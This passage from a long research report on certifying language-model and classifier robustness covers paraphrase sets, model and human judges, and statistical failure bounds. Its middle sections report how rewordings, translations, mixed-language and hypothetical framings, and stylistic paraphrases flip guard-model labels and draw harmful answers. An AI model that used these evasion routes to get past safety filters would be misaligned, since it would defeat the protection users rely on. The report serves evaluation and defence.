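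| Images and change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are small. In Wong and Kolter's corruption experiment, three quarters of the encodings lay more than 2.7 from the centre. The generators differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a proof at radius 0.5 probably covers only mild versions of a change.

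A proof establishes that the classifier f gives the right label to every image G produces from the ball. Whether those images include the fog a car will encounter depends on G. If G ignored z and always returned x unchanged, the proof would be easy but would cover only one image. If G sometimes blurred an eight until it looked like a three, the proof would require f to label the blurred image an eight.

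Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They note that a person can examine a counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. That helps only when verification fails, since a successful proof produces no counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, therefore proposes that people also check the changes the generator has learned.

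### Why text is harder

An image generator outputs brightness values that change smoothly with z, but a text generator has to choose tokens, so its output jumps from one token to another. Suppose that after "Are you a", it gives "robot" a score of 2 + z and "person" a score of 2.05 − z, and picks the higher. It writes "person" when z is below 0.025 and "robot" when z is above it.

If z can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, the two words' scores range over [1.9, 2.1] and [1.95, 2.15], so a verifier that tracks only ranges has to allow both words. Each token the generator picks depends on the ones before it, so the uncertainty grows. With two possible tokens at each of 12 positions, the verifier has to consider 4,096 sentences, many of which the generator would never write because an early choice rules out later ones.

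The verifier could instead treat the output as a weighted average of the embeddings of "robot" and "person", which does change smoothly. But no text has that embedding, so this brings back the embedding gap.

The generator's size is also a problem, because the verifier has to analyse it as well as the model under test. A generator that writes good paraphrases is usually a large language model, far too large for current verifiers to analyse.

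Even with a perfect verifier, ordinary language models would be poorly suited as generators. They sample each token at random, so we can take z to be the random numbers used in sampling. If z ranges over all possible values, S(x) contains every text with a non-zero probability, which is nearly every text. A developer can restrict sampling to the few most probable tokens, but then has to show that the restriction removes bad paraphrases without removing good ones.

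The two properties that Wong and Kolter ask for also mean less for text than for images. An image that differs slightly from a real foggy image is still foggy, but a generated sentence can differ from a real paraphrase by one word and mean something else, as with "two" and "twelve" tablets. The text generator would also have to be trained on pairs of paraphrases, so someone would already have decided which sentences count as paraphrases.

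### From a written condition to a verification query

In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) use language models differently, to translate a condition written in English into a set that existing verifiers accept. One example is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The system handles it in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
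2. A detection model finds the beak in the particular photograph and draws a box around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. A program builds the set of all images in which only the pixels in the box change in the specified way.
5. A standard verifier checks the classifier over that set.

The language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%. Locating the object in the picture was harder. On bird photographs, the best single setting drew a correct box 55% of the time, and at least one setting did in 83% of cases. The approval step is essential because without it the verifier would often prove something about the wrong part of the picture.

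Translating a condition into a constraint can also introduce small errors. For the condition that a credit decision should not change "for applicants younger than 50", Elboher and colleagues give an example constraint of age at most 50, which includes people who are exactly 50. This error is harmless because it makes the set slightly larger, but an error in the other direction would leave out some applicants.

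Elboher and colleagues tested the system on credit data and photographs and only sketched a version for sound. The system works because each permitted operation, such as adding noise or increasing brightness, already has a numerical definition. The language model only has to choose an operation and where to apply it. "Reword this question without changing its meaning" has no such definition, and the system doesn't provide one.

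### Paraphrases that a language model writes

For text, researchers usually have a language model write several rewordings of each original. A judge rejects any that change the meaning, and the researchers run the model under test on the rest.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used such lists to study guard models, classifiers that check whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They reworded the chatbot's replies rather than the users' prompts. The original texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote and judged the paraphrases.

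A guard model gives each reply a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the dividing line. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip whenever at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original. They grouped the originals into confidently unsafe (scores up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). In the last column of the table, the paraphrases imitate Shakespeare, legal language, melodrama and pirates:

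| Guard model | Unsafe originals that flip | Ambiguous originals that flip | Safe originals that flip | Safe originals that flip, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% | 6.47% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% | 13.26% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% | 18.90% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% | 49.44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% | 9.69% |
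| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% | 11.52% |

The flips from unsafe to safe are the most worrying, since they would let a harmful reply through. But the percentages in that column are probably imprecise, because the confidently unsafe group may have been very small. A rate of 60.00% could be three out of five, whereas 0.06% requires more than 1,500 originals.

The last two columns show how much the result depends on the generator's instructions. With ordinary paraphrases, fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies flipped for any guard. With the unusual styles, the rate for the smaller Granite Guardian rose from 0.77% to 49.44%.

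Some of the flips may be correct. For example, LLaMA Guard 8B scored the original "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The original keeps everyone out, while the paraphrase keeps out only people without permission, so there is a reason to score them differently.

### How many wrong texts pass the filter?

Suppose 90% of the texts a judge accepts are correct paraphrases. A list of 100 accepted texts then contains about ten that don't belong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

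| Accepted texts that are right | Expected errors in 100 | Chance of a list without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 36 | practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a sentence that is hard to reword produces several bad paraphrases. Error-free lists are therefore more common than the table suggests, but the expected number of errors is the same.

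The 64% comes from a test in which Pinneri and Louizos ran the judge they used on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted pairs rated at least 4 as equivalent. The judge accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 (64.1%) were equivalent. When they required the judge to be at least 98% confident, 91.7% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, but it accepted only 24 pairs and missed more than 93% of the equivalent ones.

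The judge may do better on actual paraphrases, because a decent generator gets most of its rewordings right, whereas only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the candidates were equivalent and the judge made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 96% of the accepted texts would be equivalent. However, a generator's mistakes are often near misses, which are harder to spot than unrelated sentences. Using one small model to both generate and judge the paraphrases adds the risk that it accepts the same changes of meaning it tends to introduce.

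Other filters vary widely. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) accepts a rewording for ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 borderline prompts, if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's. That allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between the two embeddings, so the embeddings of two accepted rewordings of the same prompt can be up to 106 degrees apart.

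*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test. One language model must first confirm that both questions ask for exactly the same information. A second model then checks that each question implies the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the accepted pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Even at 98%, a list of 100 paraphrases would have only a 13% chance of containing no errors.

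Wrong texts distort worst-case results the most. If a list has 90 real paraphrases and ten wrong texts, and a good classifier correctly treats the ten differently but makes two real mistakes, the test reports 12 failures, ten of them false alarms. A developer can remove the false alarms by reading the 12 failures instead of all 100 texts. This would miss any wrong texts on which the model gave the expected answer, but those texts can't make the guarantee over the real paraphrases false.

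### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also used the lists to train the guard, without human labels. For each group of paraphrases, they calculated one target score and adjusted the guard so that its score for every paraphrase moved towards that target.

The choice of target matters a great deal. Using the average score as the target made the guards very consistent, partly because they labeled more replies safe. Some no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, BeaverTails, fell slightly. Consistency alone is a weak safety property, since a guard that labels every reply safe is perfectly consistent.

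Their preferred target depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which stops those few from pulling the group towards "safe". If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile.

With this target, the average flip rate across the three confidence groups fell for all six guards. It fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for LLaMA Guard 8B and from 35.0% to 6.5% for ShieldGemma 2B. These averages weight the three groups equally, although the confidently safe group was probably by far the largest. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five guards and fell by 0.13 percentage points for the other.

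Results were mixed on the unusual styles, which the guards had not seen in training. Flips among confidently unsafe replies became less common for every guard, falling from 84.85% to 27.27% for LLaMA Guard 1B. But flips among confidently safe replies became more common for three of the six guards, rising from 18.90% to 26.85% for Granite Guardian 8B. So training on one generator's paraphrases improved consistency in some respects on another kind of text, but that improvement can't be assumed.

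### Worst cases across rewordings

A model can perform well on average and still fail on particular wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They compared ordinary accuracy with strict accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every listed wording. A worst-case guarantee over the list would be true for exactly those questions.

Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points. But in up to 47% of the groups, depending on the model and dataset, answers to at least two wordings of the same question received different grades. One small model scored 16.9% on a dataset of common misconceptions, both with the original wordings and when Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across wordings. The result changed for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Larger models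 were generally more consistent, though GPT-4.1 still had mixed results on 15% of the school mathematics problems in one dataset.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured the same effect for safety. They took 370 harmful requests and gave five models from 2024 and 2025 each request in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical version. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer:

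| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rewording drew more harmful answers overall than the original, but the five forms together exposed almost twice as many failures as the original alone, because different requests failed in different forms. Random variation doesn't explain this. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wordings five times to two of the models, with the randomness setting at zero. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers still differed in wording, but neither model gave a harmful answer to a request it had previously answered safely.

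Their judge found that the four kinds of rewording preserved the request's intent in 82% to 94% of cases. If these errors were independent, about a third of the groups would contain at least one text whose intent had changed. But the changes often made a request milder. When Zhou and colleagues excluded these texts, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

On average, one form exposed 53% of the failures that all five exposed together, two forms 73%, three 85% and four 93%. The fifth form added seven percentage points, which suggests that a sixth would have found more. Zhou and colleagues warn that their five forms aren't a sample from any defined population, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many failures remain.

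A developer also can't rely on a list of wordings on which other models performed poorly. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) examined how often the same prompt was the worst of its group for every model tested. Within the Llama family, this happened in only 2% of cases.

### How varied are the paraphrases?

Asking for more paraphrases doesn't help much if they all resemble each other. One way to seek variety is to have a model repeatedly paraphrase its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 rounds in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* and found that the texts soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings. For GPT-4o-mini, each English text differed from the one two rounds earlier by only about 17% on average, measured by character edits relative to length.

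The cycle persisted when the paraphrasing alternated between four prompts or four models, so adding a second model doesn't guarantee much more variety. Choosing words more randomly did increase the differences between paraphrases. The procedure probably exaggerates the problem, because each round kept the most probable of ten candidates. A developer who randomly samples many paraphrases directly from the original would probably get more variety, but the favoured wordings would still dominate.

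Newer models may produce a less varied set of paraphrases than older ones. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared the writing of two generations of language models with human-written news. The newer models, trained to follow instructions, used a smaller range of words and grammatical constructions than the older ones, while the variety in human news stayed stable over time. The study didn't examine paraphrases, but a model that uses fewer constructions will probably also reword questions in fewer ways.

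A model that has learned to write polished English is unlikely to produce a paraphrase like "r u an machine" unless the developer thinks to ask for spelling mistakes.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who has tested a chatbot on generated paraphrases might make any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can generated paraphrases support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is safe on the listed paraphrases | A test of every text on the list | Yes |
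| The chatbot is safe on most outputs of this generator | A test of random outputs from the same generator and filter | Yes, with a stated confidence |
| The chatbot is safe on all paraphrases | A test or proof over a set that leaves none out | No |

The claim about listed paraphrases is a worst-case guarantee over a finite set. It is exact if the chatbot always picks its most probable token and the check of its answers is reliable. Contamination needn't be a serious problem, because somebody can read a list of 100 texts and remove any that aren't paraphrases. But the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases that are missing from the list.

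The claim about most outputs extends to untested texts because a random sample supports a statistical bound on the failure rate. The developer has to fix the generator, its instructions, its randomness settings and the filter before drawing the sample, since changing any of them changes the distribution. If the developer keeps only the most interesting paraphrases, the bound no longer applies. Even a valid bound allows rare failures, which an attacker can look for. A low failure rate under one set of instructions may also be a poor guide to the rate under another, as the results with pirates and Shakespeare show.

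A worst-case proof over z would support the stronger claim that the chatbot is safe on every output the generator produces from the chosen region. Wu and colleagues proved claims of this kind for small image classifiers, but the step from z to tokens is an obstacle to doing the same for text.

None of this evidence supports the claim about all paraphrases. To support it, a developer would have to show that the generator misses no paraphrase, which is impossible by testing only the generator's own outputs. The developer could at least estimate how many it misses by testing it against wordings that people wrote independently, as Wong and Kolter checked their image sets against real pairs. The 143 genuine robot questions that Gros and colleagues collected from crowd workers would be a suitable first test set.

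Generated lists are much more useful for disproving the claim about all paraphrases than for proving it. One real paraphrase that makes the chatbot fail disproves the claim, even if the generator missed others.

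## Can human judges decide which inputs belong in the set?

A developer could have people decide which texts belong in the input set by asking whether each one means the same as the original, or whether the chatbot should treat it the same way. Unlike swap lists, this works for sentences of any structure, and it comes closer to the intended set than a distance between embeddings does. But people can't judge every possible text, and their answers depend on exactly what the developer asks.

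### Same meaning, same treatment or natural wording?

Suppose the original text is "Are you a machine?" and judges see three new ones:

| New text | Same meaning? | Should the chatbot still disclose? | Sounds natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a person? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Art thou a machine? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are you a mechanic? | No | No | Yes |

"Are you a person?" isn't a paraphrase of "Are you a machine?", since an honest machine would answer no instead of yes, but the duty to disclose is the same. Conversely, a paraphrase can change the correct output. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

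For a safety guarantee, the question about treatment usually matters most, because the safety property concerns what the chatbot does. Naturalness matters when an altered text has to fool a human reader, as a phishing email does, but a jailbreak only has to work on the model. Requiring every text to sound natural would also exclude "r u an machine", which a real customer might type.

Judges can confuse these questions. The annotator guidelines in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) warn that replacing "destroy" with "save" may sound more natural than replacing it with "knock", but it reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues also advise against asking whether two passages are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the passages share most of their words.

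### What people say about word swaps

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 people all three questions. The texts came from nine attack programs, which swap words in short reviews of films and services until a classifier changes its output.

Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and in mixed order. They said whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw four altered reviews next to the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows six of the nine attacks:

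| Attack | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

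Nearly all of IGA's texts belong in the set if the criterion is having the same label as the original, but most don't if the criterion is sounding natural. For BAE's and CLARE's texts, people did little better at identifying the original label than they would have by guessing.

Across all nine attacks, participants gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the swaps probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. The share of words swapped had no measurable effect on whether the label changed. This is further evidence that counting edits is a poor way to define the set, at least for reviews of up to 50 words.

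FGA comes from Jia and colleagues, who also proved guarantees over swap lists. The texts it altered kept their label about as often as unaltered reviews did. This is somewhat reassuring about those lists, although the meaning score of 2.67 is below 3, the score for "almost".

These percentages describe texts that fooled a classifier, and the full sets probably contain a smaller share of texts that don't belong. A swap that turns a good review into a bad one is likely to change the classifier's output, so a search for failures tends to collect such texts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people write the swaps. The sentiment stayed the same in 58% of the texts that fooled the classifier and in 90% of those that didn't. Even a few texts that don't belong can still make a worst-case guarantee fail.

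### Tightening the set to human standards

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text, as both attacks were supposed to do. Ten people rated each pair of texts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that a change should count as meaning-preserving only if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

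They then restricted the changes TextFooler could make. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original text and the changed text, and rejected changes that added grammatical errors. They had chosen both thresholds by asking people at which level the meaning was preserved.

| Texts | Average rating before | Average rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
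|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The classifiers stayed the same, so changing the set caused the whole drop. Most of the classifiers' apparent fragility came from a set that included too many inputs. But the stricter thresholds must also have removed some good paraphrases, and Morris and colleagues didn't measure how many. A worst-case guarantee would still be false for at least 5% to 15% of the texts. One classifier's output changed from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

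The raters also disagreed a good deal, which an average rating of 4 does not show. On the original attacks, only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five answers, and the number was still below six after the tightening.

Later studies had similar results. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the swapped words preserved the meaning. Language models now write better alterations. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people recognised a language model's alterations as computer-written less than half as often as those of two older attacks. Even so, when annotators checked a language model's paraphrases for *Say It Another Way* (2025), most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

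### Building the judgement into the definition

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which human judgement defines the set from the start. A defender submits a classifier that must answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its full code and may submit any image, including one that resembles nothing in the training data.

At least three people look at each submitted image. The attack succeeds only if all of them find the image unambiguous and the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer. Judges are told to choose "definitely yes" only if they are confident that no other judge would say no. The bird or bicycle must also be real, fully visible and large enough to fill half the image. Classifiers must correctly label 80% of a set of ordinary images, which prevents defenders from always abstaining. Defenders can appeal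 a verdict, and the first classifier to withstand attacks for 90 days wins the main prize.

This set has much better coverage than a small region around each training image, and the unanimity rule keeps contamination low. Judging also takes little human work, because people judge only the images that attackers submit. The same rules could work for the shop's chatbot. The attacker would win if three judges agreed that a message definitely asks whether the speaker is a machine and the chatbot didn't disclose that it is.

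Surviving for 90 days wouldn't prove the property, because judges would have seen only a tiny part of the set. It wouldn't give a statistical bound either, since attackers don't pick images at random. A real contest with similar freedom followed in 2021. In its final round, people scored the successful images for unchanged meaning and visual quality (*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, 2021). *SCOOTER* (2025), an evaluation framework for such images, also requires that people don't notice the modification, which makes the set smaller.

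In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human judgments to set a limit on visible image damage that a program can then apply without people. They changed photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost or blur, and scored the visible damage from each change on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. Each kind of change was tested on 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people labelled each image.

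Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by score and used a binomial test to find the score at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost, the limit was 0.84, so the requirement is that a classifier's accuracy shouldn't drop on frosted images that score up to 0.84. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though with frost on full-size photographs, accuracy fell short by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

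A program computes the score, so it can determine exactly which images belong in the set, and nobody has to judge new ones. But the limit describes people's average performance, so some images below 0.84 may be unreadable and some above it may be clear. The limit also applies only to similar photographs, and on a collection of small, blurry images, the limit for frost was 0.61.

The similarity thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose with the help of raters are a rough equivalent for text. These thresholds have the same weakness, and they also have the embedding gap.

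### What three or five judges can establish

A panel needs a rule for deciding from its votes whether a text belongs in the set. Suppose half of the candidate texts belong, each judge accepts 90% of the texts that belong and 20% of those that don't, and the judges err independently.

| Rule for accepting a text | Coverage | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 99.9% | 33% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 9.7% |
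| All three | 73% | 1.1% |
| At least three of five | 99% | 5.5% |
| At least four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
| All five | 59% | 0.05% |

If all three judges must accept a text, coverage is 0.9³ ≈ 73%. A wrong text gets in with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so contamination is 0.008/(0.729 + 0.008) ≈ 1.1%. Requiring four of five judges to accept does better on both measures, but it needs two more judges.

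The best rule depends on the developer's goal. Unanimity suits a contest, where every counterexample should be a real failure. A developer who wants to protect customers may prefer to accept any text that at least one judge accepts, since disclosing to someone who didn't ask does little harm. In practice, judges share some mistakes, so unanimous panels wrongly accept more texts than the table shows.

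Voting doesn't settle exactly which borderline texts belong in the set. If 70% of people would accept a text, a panel of three accepts it unanimously only 34% of the time, so two panels following the same rule will often define different sets. The developer can avoid this by setting a threshold on the degree of membership, such as acceptance by at least 90% of adult English speakers, but a small panel can't establish that a text meets it. With 95% confidence, three yes votes out of three show that at least 37% of the population would accept the text, and five out of five show at least 55%. Showing 90% takes 29 yes votes out of 29.

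That figure is for one text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports similar numbers for a different task. Under one common error measure, its simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements required at least 25 raters per text, even with 1,000 texts.

People can also judge only a sample of texts. If they check 299 texts drawn at random from a formal set and all of them belong, the developer can say with 95% confidence that contamination is below 1% for texts drawn that way. This doesn't show that any particular unchecked text belongs. It also doesn't measure coverage, which requires texts from another source. Groups of raters disagree systematically about harm, so for that judgment the developer also has to justify the choice of rater population.

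### Replacing people with a model

A language model can judge far more texts than people can. If its version and instructions are fixed and its answers don't vary at random, it also makes membership exact. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, define the set around a question q this way:

> A(q) = { q′ : the judge says that q implies q′ and that q′ implies q }

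Two people checked 150 examples, and their agreement with the judge had kappas of 0.68 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two annotators whom Bhagat and Hovy asked about paraphrases. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judge and three experts agreed 94% of the time on whether a change preserved meaning. Percent agreement can be misleading when nearly all the pairs preserve meaning, because a judge that always said yes would also score well. On finer ratings of paraphrase quality, the rank correlation between judge and experts was only 0.447.

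Model judges do worse on texts that come from an attack. *SPARTA* (2025) checked 310 pairs of original and altered prompts by hand and found that its judge had accepted many that weren't paraphrases. Most of the judge's mistakes were among pairs it had given the top score. The filter that Pinneri and Louizos used for their guard models also let in many texts it should have rejected. An attack program that keeps only texts the judge accepts and the model gets wrong will find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

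The opposite mistake, rejecting texts that belong, is harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot fails on five of 100 genuine paraphrases, and the judge wrongly rejects ten of the 100. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, on average 4.5 of the five failures stay in the set. If both models misread the same unusual wordings, the judge rejects all five failures, and the chatbot passes on every text that remains. The developer's guarantee is then true, but it covers a set that leaves out the inputs on which the chatbot fails.

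Models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and that they especially overrate weaker models from their own provider. Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both as their judge and as one of the models they tested. It agreed with people to a similar degree on its own outputs and on another model's, which is evidence against favouritism. But the judge could still reject genuine paraphrases that it would misread.

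Adding more judges seems an obvious remedy. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the paraphrases that several models accepted, and their findings held. But several models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to the judgement that Sharma and colleagues need. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the average correlation φ between the judges' errors and converted it into an effective number of independent votes:

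> k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The test deliberately included many disputed sentence pairs, for which a "wrong" answer may be defensible. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six.

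Newer or different judges may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of models built specifically to make decisions, even with each company's more capable versions.

A model judge's instructions are part of the definition too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to several judges in four ways. Human annotators rated the versions as highly equivalent, but the judges often gave inconsistent verdicts across them. Two developers who use different wording to ask the same model for "texts with the same meaning" may therefore get different sets.

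Statistical tests can help decide whether a model may replace a human labeler. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced one that needs only a modest number of human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to cases where different people label different texts. The extended test repeatedly draws a panel of people for each text, replaces one person with the model, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. It often needs only about 100 texts.

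Passing such a test shows that the judge model is about as good as a typical annotator on texts like those in the sample. It doesn't show how the judge handles texts an attacker has selected, or whether it shares blind spots with the chatbot. To look for shared blind spots, people have to check a sample of the texts the judge rejected, and the developer has to run the chatbot on any that belong in the set.

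## What does a guarantee over a probability distribution of prompts say?

A guarantee over a probability distribution of prompts limits how often a randomly drawn prompt fails, whereas a worst-case guarantee rules out failure on every input in the set. A few hundred random samples can give a useful estimate of the failure rate, even when the set is far too large to list and the developer can only send prompts to the model. But the estimate holds only if prompts arrive with the same probabilities as in testing, which isn't the case when attackers choose them.

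### Why ask how often a model fails?

People who favour asking how often a model fails argue that asking whether it can ever fail gets the same answer for every large model. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that prompts are so diverse that some will always draw a biased reply, and that attack programs find such prompts. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) add in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* that a yes-or-no answer is useless for comparing models. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of ten and one that does so in one out of ten million both get a "yes".

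This is a good argument about comparing models over very large sets, but it doesn't make every worst-case guarantee uninformative. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues describe statistical certification as the only formal method they know of for certifying language model systems. Kumar and colleagues proved a worst-case guarantee for erase-and-check, a filter placed in front of a chatbot, that covers strings added to a harmful prompt. The guarantee concerns only the filter, so the filter can protect a chatbot of any size.

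### What a run of clean samples proves

Let D be the distribution of prompts and p the chatbot's true failure rate on prompts from D. If a developer draws n prompts independently and runs the chatbot on each, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a clean run, the developer can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

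The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Samples, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. If a run contains k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer. For example, one failure in 300 samples raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The method can also give a lower bound, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or more failures. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so 50 samples with no failures give an interval from 0 to 7.1%. The published certificates below use intervals of this kind.

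The bound doesn't depend on the size of the input set. Fifty clean samples give the same bound for 12 questions as for 10⁹⁴ prompts, so the method works for sets too large for any verifier to handle. It also doesn't need access to the model's weights.

Low failure rates take many samples to establish, because a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many. Chaudhary and colleagues report that a certificate based on 50 samples takes one or two minutes. At that speed, the three million samples for a one-in-a-million bound would take between six and twelve weeks. Even with that bound, a shop whose chatbot answers a million questions a day could still expect up to one failure a day.

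The samples must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the developer must choose n in advance. Someone who recomputes the bound after every sample and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Even when these conditions are met, up to 5% of certificates can be wrong, which matters when a study issues hundreds of them. To be 95% confident that 250 certificates are all correct, a researcher could require 99.98% confidence in each. From 50 clean samples, the researcher could then conclude only that a failure rate is below about 17%.

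The method bounds the rate at which a judge reports failures. If the judge misses a fifth of the real failures and raises no false alarms, a bound of 1% on reported failures implies a bound of 1.25% on real failures.

### Random prefixes on fixed prompts

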